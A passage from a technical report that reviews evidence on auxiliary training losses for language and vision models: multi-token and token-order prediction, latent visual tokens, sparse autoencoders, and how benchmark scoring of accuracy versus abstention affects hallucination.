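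Zhou and colleagues repeated only the comparison with one further token. ECHO-1's average score was 0.52 points above MTP-1's in the first pair of runs and 0.78 above in the second. The agreement is encouraging, but with only two pairs, the 95% confidence interval for the average lead runs from about −1.0 to 2.3. Results on individual benchmarks varied much more between pairs. On MATH, ECHO-1 was 1.7 points ahead in the first pair and 0.8 behind in the second. When the first pair was trained on twice as much text, ECHO-1 led by 0.50 points, but extending the same two runs is weak evidence of how a new pair would turn out.

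### Comparisons with plain next-token training

*KORMo* (2025), a report on building an open Korean and English model, compared DeepSeek's version of multi-token prediction with next-token loss alone, using a model with 1.3 billion parameters trained on 60 billion tokens of English web text. The next-token model averaged 43.38 on nine scores and the multi-token model 41.35, so the team used next-token loss for its final model of 10.8 billion parameters.

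This average also depends heavily on ARC-Easy, a test of school science, which accounts for 1.79 of the 2.02-point gap. The other eight scores differ by only 0.26 on average. But the average probably understates the harm here. The multi-token model was also 8.7 points worse on PIQA and 8.3 worse on HellaSwag, two tests of everyday reasoning, and its gains came mostly on tests that are uninformative for models this small. Its OpenBookQA score rose from 23.0 to 27.6, but guessing among the four options would give 25. Two more gains came from TruthfulQA, which counts twice in the average. It asks about popular misconceptions, so a model that has learned less from the web may do better on it.

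The KORMo team suggests that its model was too small and had too little data for multi-token prediction. Size and data alone can't explain such a large drop, because Teoh's 1.2-billion-parameter models trained on about half as much text and scored 71.2 on ARC-Easy with next-token loss and 70.8 with multi-token prediction. The weight on the extra loss, the learning rate or some other detail of KORMo's set-up may have mattered more. But if multi-token prediction helps only in larger models, a test at 1.3 billion parameters could wrongly rule it out for a model eight times the size.

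### Why distant tokens may be too hard to predict

Zuhri, Fuadi and Aji (2026), in *Predicting the Order of Upcoming Tokens Improves Language Modeling*, argue that predicting the exact token several places ahead is too difficult to be a good extra loss. They point out that in Gloeckle and colleagues' experiments, multi-token prediction harmed small models on code, and predicting eight tokens ahead was worse than predicting four. They also trained a very small model with 16 heads and found that the loss was higher and fell more slowly for more distant tokens.

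That last result is weak evidence because distant tokens are harder for any model to predict, and a head with a high loss can still give the trunk a useful training signal. Zuhri and colleagues also note that their own method has a lower loss, but the two losses measure performance on different tasks.

Token-order prediction trains a model to predict only the order in which upcoming tokens will appear. At each position, a token that next appears d places ahead gets a score of W − d, where W is the length of the window. In "the cat sat on the mat", the order after "the cat" would be "sat", "on", "the", "mat". One extra output layer learns to reproduce this ranking, and developers discard the layer after training.

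Zuhri and colleagues trained models of three sizes with each loss. At 7 billion parameters, the average over nine benchmarks was 50.0 for plain next-token training, 49.2 for Gloeckle and colleagues' method, 48.6 for DeepSeek's and 51.4 for token order. About half of token order's lead over plain training came from TriviaQA, a quiz benchmark, but token order also scored higher than plain training on six of the other eight.

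They also ran a more direct test of looking ahead. In a star graph, several paths lead out from one starting point, and the model must write out the path that ends at a given goal. It can't choose the right first step unless it has worked out where each path leads. With five paths of length five, guessing the first step and then following that path would succeed 20% of the time. Plain next-token training succeeded 0.1% of the time, both multi-token methods with four heads succeeded about 19% of the time, and token order succeeded every time. This tests the intended benefit much more precisely than an average of general benchmarks does, though it does not show that the model will write better code.

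Token order is much less useful for speeding up generation. On Wikipedia text, the 7-billion-parameter model accepted 1.52 tokens per pass, compared with 3.03 for DeepSeek's method. Developers could reasonably choose different losses depending on whether they wanted speed or accuracy.

Teoh attributes the problem more to noise than to distance. The multi-token gradient has a helpful component, which pulls each further head towards the model's own later next-token prediction, and a harmful one, which depends on which token happened to come next in the text. The harmful component made up about 80% of the gradient reaching the trunk, but its signal-to-noise ratio was about a quarter of the helpful component's. Teoh's method, Soft-MTP, keeps the harmful component out of the trunk and the further heads. It still predicts tokens at exact distances, so its better results suggest that distance is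 not the whole problem. The two explanations are compatible, since both methods replace a single correct token with a less strict target.

### How well next-token loss predicts later performance

In Teoh's experiments, next-token loss predicts accuracy well across model sizes. From the smallest plain model to the largest, perplexity fell from 15.2 to 10.6 and average accuracy on eight tasks rose from 47.4% to 56.8%, or about 2.6 points for every 0.1 reduction in loss. Applying this rate to the multi-token models gives the drop in accuracy to expect if accuracy depended only on next-token loss.

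| Parameters | Rise in next-token loss from multi-token training | Expected change in accuracy | Actual change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 167 million | 0.048 | −1.2 | −0.6 |
| 332 million | 0.040 | −1.0 | −0.4 |
| 689 million | 0.034 | −0.9 | −0.3 |
| 1.2 billion | 0.030 | −0.8 | 0.0 |

At every size, the multi-token model lost less accuracy than we would predict from its next-token loss. The gap was larger with Soft-MTP, where the largest model was predicted to lose about 0.4 points but gained 0.6. Each of these differences is small enough to be noise, and the calculation assumes a steady relationship between loss and accuracy. But accuracy was higher than predicted in every case, as we would expect if multi-token training taught the model something that next-token loss doesn't measure.

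Research on choosing training data shows the same difference between broad and close comparisons. *On the Effect of Pretraining Corpora on In-context Learning* (2022) found that perplexity and later-task performance improved together during a single training run, but that perplexity was not a strong predictor across models trained on different collections of text. Even across collections, the one with the lowest perplexity gave the best results and the one with the highest gave the worst.

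In *Aioli*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained models with 160 million parameters on different mixtures of text. Models with lower perplexity tended to have worse average performance on later tasks (correlation 0.529). The researchers attribute this to the difference between the pretraining text and the tasks.

Their explanation fits the results of *Optimizing Pre-Training Data Mixtures with Mixtures of Data Expert Models* (2025), which compared models with 510 million parameters. Average loss on the pretraining sources had a rank correlation of only 0.28 with accuracy on later tasks, while loss on text from similar tasks had a correlation of 0.84. A developer who wants the convenience of a loss can therefore make it a much better predictor of later accuracy by measuring it on more relevant text.

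More recent evidence falls between these results. *Every Part Has Its Role* (2026) altered training data by part of speech and found that models whose perplexity improved more also tended to improve more in accuracy. The correlations were 0.38 and 0.30 for two ways of altering the data, so perplexity accounted for only about 14% and 9% of the variation in accuracy. Some models improved on one measure and got worse on the other.

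Different data can't explain every mismatch between pretraining loss and performance on later tasks. In *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream* (2023), Liu and colleagues found that models with the same pretraining loss could perform differently on later tasks, depending on model size, training length and training algorithm. They linked better performance to flatter solutions, in which small changes to the parameters raise the loss less.

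### Performance after fine-tuning

Most people use a pretrained model only after further training, so developers can also judge an extra loss by how well the model performs after that training. Teoh removed the extra prediction heads and fine-tuned each 1.2-billion-parameter model with next-token loss alone. Models pretrained with Soft-MTP beat those pretrained with plain next-token loss on all eight scores for code and mathematics. Two of the leads were only 0.05 and 0.2 points, but the Soft-MTP model scored 43.9 on one programming measure, compared with 39.0 for the next-token model.

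Fine-tuning can also reveal a problem that the loss does not show. Zuhri and colleagues continued training their models on mathematics, keeping each model's extra loss. At 1.8 billion parameters, the model with DeepSeek's method scored 2.7 on GSM8K, compared with 39.2 for plain next-token training and 38.6 for Gloeckle and colleagues' method. Yet the training losses of the DeepSeek-style models looked normal, and their next-token loss was usually lower than with Gloeckle and colleagues' method.

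Zuhri and colleagues suspect overfitting. Their result probably doesn't show that DeepSeek's method is unsuitable for mathematics, because Teoh's model with the same kind of heads scored 48.6 after training on the same amount of the same mathematics data. Teoh removed the heads before that training, so keeping the extra loss during fine-tuning may have caused Zuhri's result. A bug in the code is also possible. Whatever the cause, a developer who looked only at the loss would not have noticed a problem.

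The ranking of two extra losses can also change after fine-tuning. Zhou and colleagues trained a version of ECHO that predicts up to seven further tokens. It was 0.77 points behind ECHO-1.5 after pretraining but 0.49 ahead after fine-tuning. They suggest that fine-tuning made better use of what the model had learned about distant tokens, but they fine-tuned each model only once. The seven-token version beat the fine-tuned MTP-1 by 2.10 points, and ECHO-1.5 beat it by 1.61. They did not fine-tune MTP-3, so these results don't show whether ECHO beats the DeepSeek design when both predict three further tokens.

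A lower pretraining loss can come with worse performance after fine-tuning. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer and colleagues (2025) compared two versions of the open model OLMo-1B, one pretrained on 2.3 trillion tokens and the other on 3 trillion. After instruction tuning, the 3-trillion-token version did over 2% worse on several standard benchmarks. They found that longer pretraining had made the model more sensitive to later changes in its parameters. An extra loss might increase or reduce this sensitivity, and testing only the pretrained model would not reveal the change.

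### Why benchmark averages can mislead

One benchmark can determine the result even when scores are averaged over many, although an average seems safer than any single score. The table shows the calculation made for ECHO, repeated for the other experiments.

| Comparison | Average difference | Benchmark with the largest effect | Its contribution | Average without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues: ECHO-3 against MTP-3 | +0.97 | BBH | +0.70 | +0.29 |
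| KORMo: multi-token against next-token | −2.02 | ARC-Easy | −1.79 | −0.26 |
| Teoh, 1.2 billion parameters: multi-token against next-token | +0.05 | OpenBookQA | +0.30 | −0.29 |
| Teoh, 1.2 billion parameters: Soft-MTP against next-token | +0.55 | OpenBookQA | +0.43 | +0.14 |
| Zuhri and colleagues, 7 billion parameters: token order against next-token | +1.37 | TriviaQA | +0.74 | +0.71 |

A simple average weights every benchmark equally, so the ones with the largest swings affect it most. These swings may come from a small number of questions. OpenBookQA's test set has 500 questions, so Soft-MTP's 3.4-point lead there is a difference of 17 questions, and a score of 30% has a standard error of about two points.

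Adding more benchmarks reduces this noise only if the added benchmarks can distinguish between the models. Zhou and colleagues left out three benchmarks because every model scored close to the minimum, but they kept LiveCodeBench, a programming test on which their six models scored between 5 and 7 out of 100. Using related benchmarks can also count the same ability more than once.

Results also vary randomly between training runs, and adding more questions can't remove that error. Zhou and colleagues estimate that evaluating the same pair of models again changes the average gap by about 0.13 points. That figure doesn't include variation between training runs or from the choice of questions. If the 14 benchmarks are treated as a sample of possible tasks, ECHO-3's lead has a standard error of 0.87 points, nearly as large as the lead.

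Developers should choose their main benchmarks before training and publish every score, along with the average recalculated without its most influential benchmark. If removing one benchmark changes the decision, they would learn more from additional training runs and a second test of the same ability than from adding unrelated benchmarks.

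## Losses on internal representations judged by similarity, sparsity and reconstruction

Multi-token losses score a model's predictions, while other extra losses score its *representations*, the lists of numbers that pass between its layers. A developer might want these to resemble the output of a trained image model, for example, or to consist mostly of zeros. Researchers can't directly observe whether a representation is good, so they often measure its quality with the loss itself or something close to it. This measure is precise and easy to compute, and it nearly always improves during training. But in Sengupta's audit, some losses changed representations exactly as intended without reliably improving accuracy.

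Representation alignment (REPA) is a loss that trains an image generator's internal representations to match, patch by patch, the features a trained image encoder computes from the same picture. *Pixel-Space Diffusion Transformers* (2026) warns of an "alignment shortcut", in which the generator lowers the alignment loss by recovering the picture's general category without learning its full detail.

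REPA speeds up training, but the obvious way to choose an encoder to copy, by how well its features identify objects, works poorly. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) reports that, in a comparison of 27 encoders, the quality of the generated images depended much more on the features' spatial structure, meaning which patches of a picture have similar features. *What matters for Representation Alignment* (2025) modified REPA to transfer more of this structure. With one encoder, the change reduced FID, a measure of how far generated images differ statistically from real ones, from 26.5 to 13.2. Researchers had to judge the images, rather than the alignment, to discover that spatial structure mattered more.

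### Latent tokens and their visual targets

Some recent vision-language models, which answer questions about images, produce *latent tokens* before they answer. These are vectors that do not stand for words, and the model takes each one as its next input. Developers hope these tokens work like a mental picture of the relevant part of the image.

Zhang, Fang and Liang (2026), in *Cosine Misleads*, trained a model with 3 billion parameters in this way on 438,000 questions about images. The dataset marks the region that matters for each question with a box. The training loss was

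L = L_answer + λ · MSE(h, v), with λ = 0.1,

where L_answer is the next-token loss, h is a latent token, v is the image encoder's representation of the marked region, and MSE is the mean squared difference between the two. Researchers usually report how well such models match their targets as the cosine similarity between h and v, which is 1 for a perfect match in direction.

Cosine similarity is a close substitute for the trained loss, so judging the signal by it is almost the same as judging the signal by its own loss, even though Zhang and colleagues computed it on held-out images. They also gave the model the correct targets as inputs while measuring it, whereas a model answering a real question has to rely on the latent tokens it has produced itself.

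They trained five variants. One added noise to the visual inputs during training, and another dropped the visual loss for the last 1,000 of 2,500 steps. Two "progressive" variants first matched a larger region around the box and then the box itself, and one of these had a free stage in between. The main test was V*Bench, which has 191 multiple-choice questions about small details in cluttered scenes.

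| Variant | Cosine | Accuracy (%) | Probe at the answer (%) | Probe at the latent token (%) | Change with latent tokens set to zero (points) | Largest change under any corruption (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.555 | 70.2 | 69.1 | 32.5 | −2.6 | −2.6 |
| Added noise | 0.556 | 71.7 | 66.0 | 41.9 | −2.6 | −2.6 |
| Visual loss dropped late | 0.464 | 69.6 | 64.9 | 33.0 | −1.1 | +2.1 |
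| Progressive, two stages | 0.777 | 57.1 | 50.2 | 35.6 | 0.0 | +2.1 |
| Progressive, three stages | 0.769 | 57.1 | 48.7 | 34.6 | +2.1 | +4.2 |

The progressive variants matched their targets much better than the baseline but lost 13 points of accuracy. Across all five variants, the correlation between cosine similarity and accuracy was −0.94.

### Why the correlation is weak evidence

The negative correlation comes entirely from the two progressive variants. Among the other three, the correlation is +0.73, which also means very little because their accuracies differ by at most four questions. The five points form two clusters, so almost any property that separates the progressive variants from the rest will correlate strongly with accuracy. For example, a label recording only whether a variant is progressive has a correlation of −0.99 with accuracy, which is stronger than cosine's.

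Zhang and colleagues give a 95% interval of −0.99 to −0.61 for the correlation. They calculated it by simulating different numbers of right answers for each variant, so it accounts for chance variation in the questions but not in training or in the choice of variants. They trained each variant once. The progressive variants differ from the baseline in their cosine, but they also produce more latent tokens and have to match two regions. Any of these differences could have lowered their accuracy.

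The drop is probably real for these trained models. It amounts to 25 of the 191 questions, and the progressive variants also scored 5 to 6 points lower on BLINK, a second test of visual perception, though only 1 to 2 points lower on a third. The experiment is therefore a good counterexample to the assumption that closer matching means better answers, but it doesn't establish the stronger claim that cosine ranks models backwards.

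### Two diagnostics for latent tokens

Zhang and colleagues also tested whether the latent tokens contribute to the answer. They trained linear probes to predict the correct answer's letter from the model's internal activity. Probes on the state from which the model produces its answer were right 49% to 69% of the time, compared with 33% to 42% for probes on the last latent token.

The second probe did worse than these figures suggest. Zhang and colleagues give 25% as the chance level, but the correct letters on V*Bench are unevenly distributed. Always choosing A would score 37%, so four of the five probes at the latent token did worse than a constant guess. A latent token might still hold useful detail about the image without revealing the answer's letter, and a probe with 2,048 inputs and fewer than 200 examples can easily miss information. The high score at the answer position is unsurprising,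 because the model produces its answer from that state. The probes show only where the answer is easy to read, not which parts of the model it depends on.

A *corruption test* addresses that directly. Researchers replace part of a model's internal activity while it is working and check whether its answers get worse. Zhang and colleagues set the latent tokens to zero, added noise at three levels, or swapped in latent tokens from another question. Accuracy fell by at most 2.6 points, or five questions, and the largest change in either direction was a rise of 4.2 points.

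This is much better evidence than the correlation, because it compares each model with itself and does not depend on how the five variants are grouped. If removing the latent tokens lowers a model's score by less than 3 points, their content can't explain a 13-point gap between models. With 191 questions, the test can't rule out a small contribution or support finer distinctions. Zhang and colleagues point out that swapping the tokens helped the baseline and hurt the variant trained with noise, but the scores changed by three questions and one question, respectively.

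They argue that the next-token loss rewards any computation that leads to the right answer, and nothing forces that computation to pass through the latent tokens. They conclude that the visual loss changes the model through its shared parameters instead. That is plausible, but none of the five variants was trained without the visual loss from the start, so the experiment can't show whether the visual loss improved accuracy, or by how much.

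### Corruption tests on other models

Two other teams found the same thing in models they had not designed for the purpose. In *Imagination Helps Visual Reasoning, But Not Yet in Latent Space*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) replaced every latent token in the Monet model with one fixed vector. Accuracy rose by 0.5 points on V*Bench and fell by 1.0 and 0.7 points on two other benchmarks. They also asked Monet 30 new questions about image regions it had already examined, giving it only the latent tokens. It did worse than guessing from the question text, though it could answer most of them when shown the image.

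Viveiros, Gonçalves and colleagues (2026) tested four published models in *What's Holding Back Latent Visual Reasoning?* For each model and benchmark in their main comparison, at least one uninformative replacement kept accuracy within 2 points of normal.

On one dataset, setting the latent tokens to zero cut the accuracy of a version of Monet from 76% to 41%, but the same model scored 78% when Viveiros and colleagues skipped the tokens altogether. The zeros probably disrupted the model because its training had included no such inputs. A fall in accuracy under one kind of corruption therefore doesn't by itself show that a model relies on the information in its latent tokens, and researchers should try several kinds. If accuracy survives even one that removes all the information, the model did not need that information to reach its score.

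Viveiros and colleagues retrained LanteRn, one of the four models, on two tasks designed to require latent tokens, to check that their test could detect reliance on them. In one, they masked the part of the image needed for the answer, so that only the latent tokens could supply that information. In the other, the model had to apply a rotation to a Tetris-like shape, and the latent tokens came from a picture that demonstrated the rotation. They also trained models without the visual loss, replacing the latent tokens with meaningless placeholders called "pause tokens".

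| Latent tokens supplied at test time | Ordinary images (%) | Needed region masked (%) | Shape rotation (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct ones, computed from the helper picture | 79 | 75 | 86 |
| From an unrelated picture | 78 | 61 | 30 |
| Noise | 79 | 59 | 26 |
| Zeros | 80 | 59 | 25 |
| Separate model trained with placeholders | 79 | 59 | 34 |

In the last two columns, accuracy collapses without the correct latent tokens, so the test can detect when a model relies on them. In the first column, changing the tokens doesn't affect accuracy, and the model trained with placeholders does just as well. That comparison, which *Cosine Misleads* lacks, suggests that the visual loss added nothing for ordinary images. Viveiros and colleagues attribute this to the training data, where the target is usually a cropped part of an image the model can already see, so the model doesn't need the copy.

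The rotation task also showed that LanteRn had learned to use good latent tokens but not to make them. When it had to produce its own, it scored 33%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. Its latent tokens for different ordinary images were almost identical, with an average cosine similarity of 0.98.

This kind of collapse can occur even when the cosine to the targets is high. If the targets have an average pairwise cosine of s, a single fixed vector pointing in their average direction has an average cosine of about √s with them. Viveiros and colleagues measured s = 0.60 for LanteRn's targets on ordinary images and 0.96 for Monet's, so a vector that carries no information about the image would score about 0.77 and 0.98.

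A developer who reports cosine similarity should give this fixed-vector score as a baseline. A better check is whether each latent token is closer to its own target than to other images' targets. Viveiros and colleagues ranked 300 targets by their similarity to each latent token. In every model, the correct target was in the top ten at most 10% of the time, compared with the 3.3% expected from random ranking.

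### Sparse autoencoders

A language model's internal activity is also hard to read because a single neuron often responds to many unrelated concepts. Researchers think a model represents concepts as directions in the space of its activity and adds together the directions for the concepts that apply. At the word "Canada", for instance, the sum might include directions for "country", "North America" and "starts with C".

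A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) is a small separate network that tries to recover these directions. It takes a vector x of the language model's activity, encodes it as a longer vector h, and decodes that into an approximation x̂:

h = ReLU(W_E x + b_E)

x̂ = W_D h + b_D

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each entry of h is a unit, which is active when its value is above zero, and each column of W_D is the direction that one unit adds to the reconstruction. In the basic design, training adjusts the weights W and biases b to minimise

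L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖h‖₁.

The first term of the loss is the reconstruction error. The second term penalizes the sum of the units' values, which pushes most of them to zero. In this report's terms, reconstruction is the main objective and sparsity is the extra signal. Researchers want each unit to stand for one understandable concept, but neither term measures whether it does.

Sparsity and reconstruction are each easy to achieve alone. An SAE with no sparsity penalty can copy its input, and one whose units never fire is perfectly sparse. Researchers train SAEs at several levels of sparsity and plot reconstruction against L0, the average number of active units. They usually prefer the design with the better reconstruction at each L0. Some measure reconstruction by replacing the activation x with the SAE's reconstruction x̂ inside the language model. Suppose the model's next-token loss is normally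 3.0, rises to 11.0 when zeros replace x, and is 3.4 when x̂ does. The SAE has then recovered 7.6 of the 8.0 increase in loss, or 95%.

Plotting a frontier is sound when both axes measure things the developers want, but better reconstruction at a given sparsity doesn't guarantee better features. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) gives the extreme case of an SAE with unlimited units, which could devote one to every possible input and so reconstruct perfectly at an L0 of 1 without explaining anything.

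### Rankings in SAEBench

Karvonen and colleagues trained more than 200 SAEs of seven designs and scored them on eight measures. At an L0 below 100, the designs were clearly separated on the plot, with BatchTopK first, Matryoshka SAEs fifth, and the basic design above last.

Matryoshka SAEs contain nested groups of units, and each group must reconstruct the input without the units outside it. This encourages the smallest group to keep general concepts and leaves details to the larger ones. At an L0 between 40 and 200, Matryoshka SAEs came first on five of the eight measures. Karvonen and colleagues put the advantage of hierarchical designs such as Matryoshka at 30% to 40% on two of these, absorption and spurious correlation removal.

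A sparsity penalty can damage features through absorption. Suppose one unit stands for "mammal" and another for "pig". A pig activates both, so the SAE can activate one fewer unit by turning the first into "mammal except pig". Sparsity improves, but a researcher who relies on the "mammal" unit to detect mammals will miss pigs.

As the number of units in an SAE grew from about 4,000 to 65,000, reconstruction generally improved for every design. Most designs got worse at keeping concepts separate, but Matryoshka SAEs generally got better at it. The plot doesn't show this difference.

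Matryoshka SAEs were often no better than the others above an L0 of 200. Their advantage on spurious correlation removal appeared with Gemma-2-2B but not with the much smaller Pythia-160M. Karvonen and colleagues suggest this is because the smaller model represents the tested concepts too weakly.

### How the plot can favour wrong features

SAEBench shows that the plot and the other tests disagree, but it can't show directly which is right because nobody knows a real language model's true features. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) instead generated artificial activity from 50 known feature directions, of which 11 were active on average. They made some features tend to occur together and others apart.

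They then compared two SAEs at an L0 of 5. One had the correct directions built in, and the other learned its own. The correct SAE had a reconstruction error of 4.88 and the trained one 2.73, although the trained one's units were mixtures of several features. The usual plot of reconstruction against sparsity would therefore rank the correct SAE below the trained one.

A small invented example explains why. Suppose only one unit may fire, feature A is always present, and feature B accompanies it a fraction q of the time. Both have strength 1 and point at right angles. A correct unit for A always misses B, so its average squared error is q. A mixed unit that writes A plus a times B has an average error of

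(1 − q)a² + q(1 − a)².

The error is smallest at a = q, where it equals q(1 − q), which is always less than q. If B accompanies A 40% of the time, mixing in 0.4 of B cuts the error from 0.40 to 0.24. The SAE reconstructs better because its unit now represents a mixture of A and B.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso prove a general version of this result. When L0 is below the true number of active features, the correct solution is not a local minimum of the expected reconstruction error, so training moves away from it. In one experiment with five features, two of them active on average, they started an SAE at the correct solution with L0 set to 1.8, and it still learned mixtures. With L0 set to the true value, SAEs recovered the planted features in both experiments.

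The problem therefore comes from demanding too much sparsity, which is hard to notice because researchers don't know the right L0 for a real model. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained SAEs on two small language models and tested how well a few units could identify known concepts. The best results came at an L0 of about 200, but many published SAEs have an L0 below 100. If 200 is roughly right, mixing can improve reconstruction across much of the range where researchers compare designs.

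They also propose a warning sign that needs no labels, the average absolute cosine between the units' directions. It rises when units mix, because mixed units share components. With planted features, it was lowest at the true L0. For one of the real models, it was nearly flat over a wide range, and they recommend it mainly for ruling out clearly wrong L0 values.

Tests with planted features show that wrong features *can* score better on the plot than correct ones, but not how often this happens in real models, whose concepts may not be separate directions at all. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) reduce the concern about artificial data with *SynthSAEBench*, a larger test that plants features with realistic hierarchies and correlations. They again found that good reconstruction did not always come with good features. They describe the test as a lower bound, because a design that fails when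 the theory holds by construction is unlikely to work on a real model.

### Objections to the tests of feature quality

The alternative tests also have problems. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, audited most of the SAEBench measures, which he had helped to develop. He repeated tests on the same SAE, tracked scores during training, and checked some of the measures against planted features. Matryoshka SAEs had come first on five measures, and two of those did badly in the audit.

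| Measure | What it tests | What the audit found |
|---|---|---|
| Absorption | Whether a general unit misses specific cases | Not audited |
| RAVEL | Whether changing one fact, such as a city's country, leaves related facts alone | Overall score varied little between repeats; no test with planted features |
| Sparse probing | Whether a few units identify a concept | Correlation of 0.48 to 0.87 with recovery of planted features |
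| Spurious correlation removal | Whether deleting a few units removes a bias from a classifier | A perfect SAE scored below 11 of 35 trained ones |
| Targeted probe perturbation | Whether deleting one concept's units leaves others intact | Correlation of −0.03 with recovery at the usual setting |

With 500 units deleted, scores on the last two tests fell as training went on, which would imply that an untrained SAE is better than a trained one. Chanin recommends abandoning both tests. Dropping them removes one of the two measures behind the 30% to 40% margins. The case for Matryoshka SAEs now rests on absorption, RAVEL and sparse probing. This evidence is weaker than Karvonen and colleagues' original result, but it still contradicts the ranking on the plot.

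*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) compares fully trained SAEs with SAEs whose directions or patterns of activity were restricted to random values. The restricted SAEs scored 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.90 for the fully trained ones, 0.69 against 0.72 for sparse probing, and 0.73 against 0.72 for editing the model's behaviour. A good score on these tests therefore can't establish that an SAE has found real features. The tests may still be able to rank SAEs, but the gap between a random SAE and a good one is so narrow that small errors matter.

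In his audit, Chanin trained four slightly different Matryoshka designs with three seeds each. Only seven of 34 scores reliably distinguished the designs, and four of those seven measured reconstruction. On several of the others, a different design came out best for each seed. Reconstruction error was also the steadiest score during training, which helps explain why researchers keep returning to it. But a precise score is no use for choosing between designs if it rewards the wrong features.

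The most reliable alternative was a version of sparse probing that uses 113 datasets instead of five. Chanin estimates that a difference of about 0.01 between two SAEs' scores exceeds the noise from repeating the test, but it may not exceed the variation between training runs.

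## Honesty, calibration and sound reasoning judged by accuracy

Losses on a language model's representations are hard to judge because nobody knows its true features. For many questions, somebody does know the right answer, so a program can measure accuracy by counting how often the model gives it. But an answer of "I don't know" counts as a failure, and the score doesn't reflect the model's stated confidence or the reasoning behind its answer. When developers reward honesty, calibration or sound reasoning, accuracy may therefore stay level or fall even though the model has improved in the way they intended.

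### A two-point loss on SimpleQA

In a post that accompanied *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai and colleagues compared two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a test of obscure facts.

| | o4-mini | gpt-5-thinking-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 24% | 22% |
| Wrong | 75% | 26% |
| No answer | 1% | 52% |

The older model, o4-mini, wins on accuracy by two points. Now suppose each wrong answer costs c points:

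score = right − c · wrong

The two models tie when 24 − 75c = 22 − 26c, which gives c = 2/49, or about 0.04. With any larger penalty, gpt-5-thinking-mini scores higher. The published percentages are rounded, so the true tie could lie between about 0.02 and 0.06, but even 0.06 is a very small penalty for a false statement.

For every 100 questions, o4-mini attempted 51 more than gpt-5-thinking-mini and ended up with 2 more right answers and 49 more wrong ones. Choosing o4-mini for its accuracy means accepting those extra errors. The models differ in other ways too, so the comparison doesn't show how either would score if it were more or less willing to answer.

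A score that penalises wrong answers can also favour a useless model. At c = 1, a model that never answers scores 0, while gpt-5-thinking-mini scores −4 and o4-mini scores −51. The model that never answers beats gpt-5-thinking-mini whenever c is above 22/26 (about 0.85). Developers should therefore publish the shares of right, wrong and missing answers alongside any combined score.

### From a penalty to a confidence threshold

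The penalty c works like λ in the honesty reward described earlier, so a model should answer only when its chance of being right is above c/(1 + c). Setting this threshold equal to t and solving for c gives the penalty that a developer needs:

c = t/(1 − t)

| Answer only above this confidence (t) | Penalty for a wrong answer (c) |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0 |
| 50% | 1 |
| 75% | 3 |
| 80% | 4 |
| 90% | 9 |

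The first row is ordinary accuracy. Kalai and colleagues prove that abstaining is never the best response under this kind of grading, whatever the test-taker believes about the answer. A benchmark can also give partial credit for abstaining. Scoring a right answer 1, "I don't know" 0.8 and a wrong answer 0 sets the same 80% threshold as a penalty of 4, because adding 4 to each penalised score and dividing by 5 gives these values.

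Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, has a language model grade answers from 1 to 10, and its instructions suggest that "I don't know" may score lower than a fair answer containing a false claim. They argue that a few extra hallucination tests can't offset hundreds of tests that reward guessing. They want the main benchmarks to state in each question a confidence threshold for answering and the matching penalty for a wrong answer.

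Stating the threshold matters because the higher the penalty for errors, the more cautious a model should be. If the penalty is hidden, no single model can be best for every user unless it is always right, but if the question states it, one model can adjust and be best at every threshold. Developers can test this by asking the same questions with several stated thresholds and checking whether the model becomes more cautious as the threshold rises.

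The incentive to guess doesn't always decide what developers do. OpenAI describes gpt-5-thinking-mini as the successor to o4-mini, even though o4-mini scored higher on SimpleQA accuracy. But SimpleQA is only one test, and Kalai and colleagues are mainly concerned with leaderboards that combine many. In May 2026, *Nature* published a peer-reviewed version of their argument, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues).

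### How benchmarks in 2026 treat abstention

Some current benchmarks penalise wrong answers. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, released in October 2026, tests factual knowledge in fields such as law, health and software engineering. Its net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so c = 1 and the threshold is 50%. When the benchmark was first released in November 2025, Artificial Analysis (2025) reported that on its difficult questions, all but three models were more likely to give a wrong answer than a right one.

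In the current version, a different model leads on each of the three measures. Gemini 4 Carbon has the best net score (54), Claude Fable 5.1 has the best accuracy (68%), and Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest hallucination rate (4%). The figures marked "about" in the table are calculated from the published scores.

| | Right | Wrong | Declined or partly right | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | about 22% | about 10% | 46 |
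| Gemini 4 Carbon | about 59% | about 5% | about 37% | 54 |

Fable 5.1 and Carbon tie at a penalty of roughly 0.5, which corresponds to a threshold of about 35%. On SimpleQA almost any penalty gave the same winner, but here the choice depends on how the model will be used. Someone who checks every answer might prefer Fable 5.1, and someone who can't check might prefer Carbon.

The hallucination rate can mislead because it is the share of wrong answers among all responses that were not right, so a model that never answers would have a perfect rate of zero. Argon is not among the top three on net score, so it answered at most about 48% of the questions correctly, which is 20 points below Fable 5.1. The questions are also unusually hard. *AA-Omniscience* (2025), which introduced the benchmark, explains that its creators filtered them to challenge frontier models, so the error rates probably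 overstate how often these models are wrong in everyday use.

Harvey LAB-AA v1.1, Artificial Analysis' version of a legal benchmark, gives no credit to legal work that contains a material hallucination, even if the work meets every other requirement. This rewards a model for leaving out a doubtful claim, but not for declining the whole task, because failed work and missing work both get no credit.

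Artificial Analysis also continues to list GPQA, MMLU-Pro and Humanity's Last Exam, which are among the nine benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues found gave no credit for "I don't know". The two groups also disagree about how far to extend penalties. Kalai and colleagues suggest adding confidence thresholds to SWE-bench, a test of fixing real software. Artificial Analysis argues that made-up facts are never acceptable but that an attempt which might fail can be useful in coding. Its argument is stronger when tests will quickly expose bad code than when a user has to find the fault.

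### Whether the model declines the right questions

A model can make fewer false statements just by answering fewer questions. *I-CALM* (2026) therefore lets a model abstain, then asks for its best guess on every question it declined. These guesses show whether it would have got those questions wrong.

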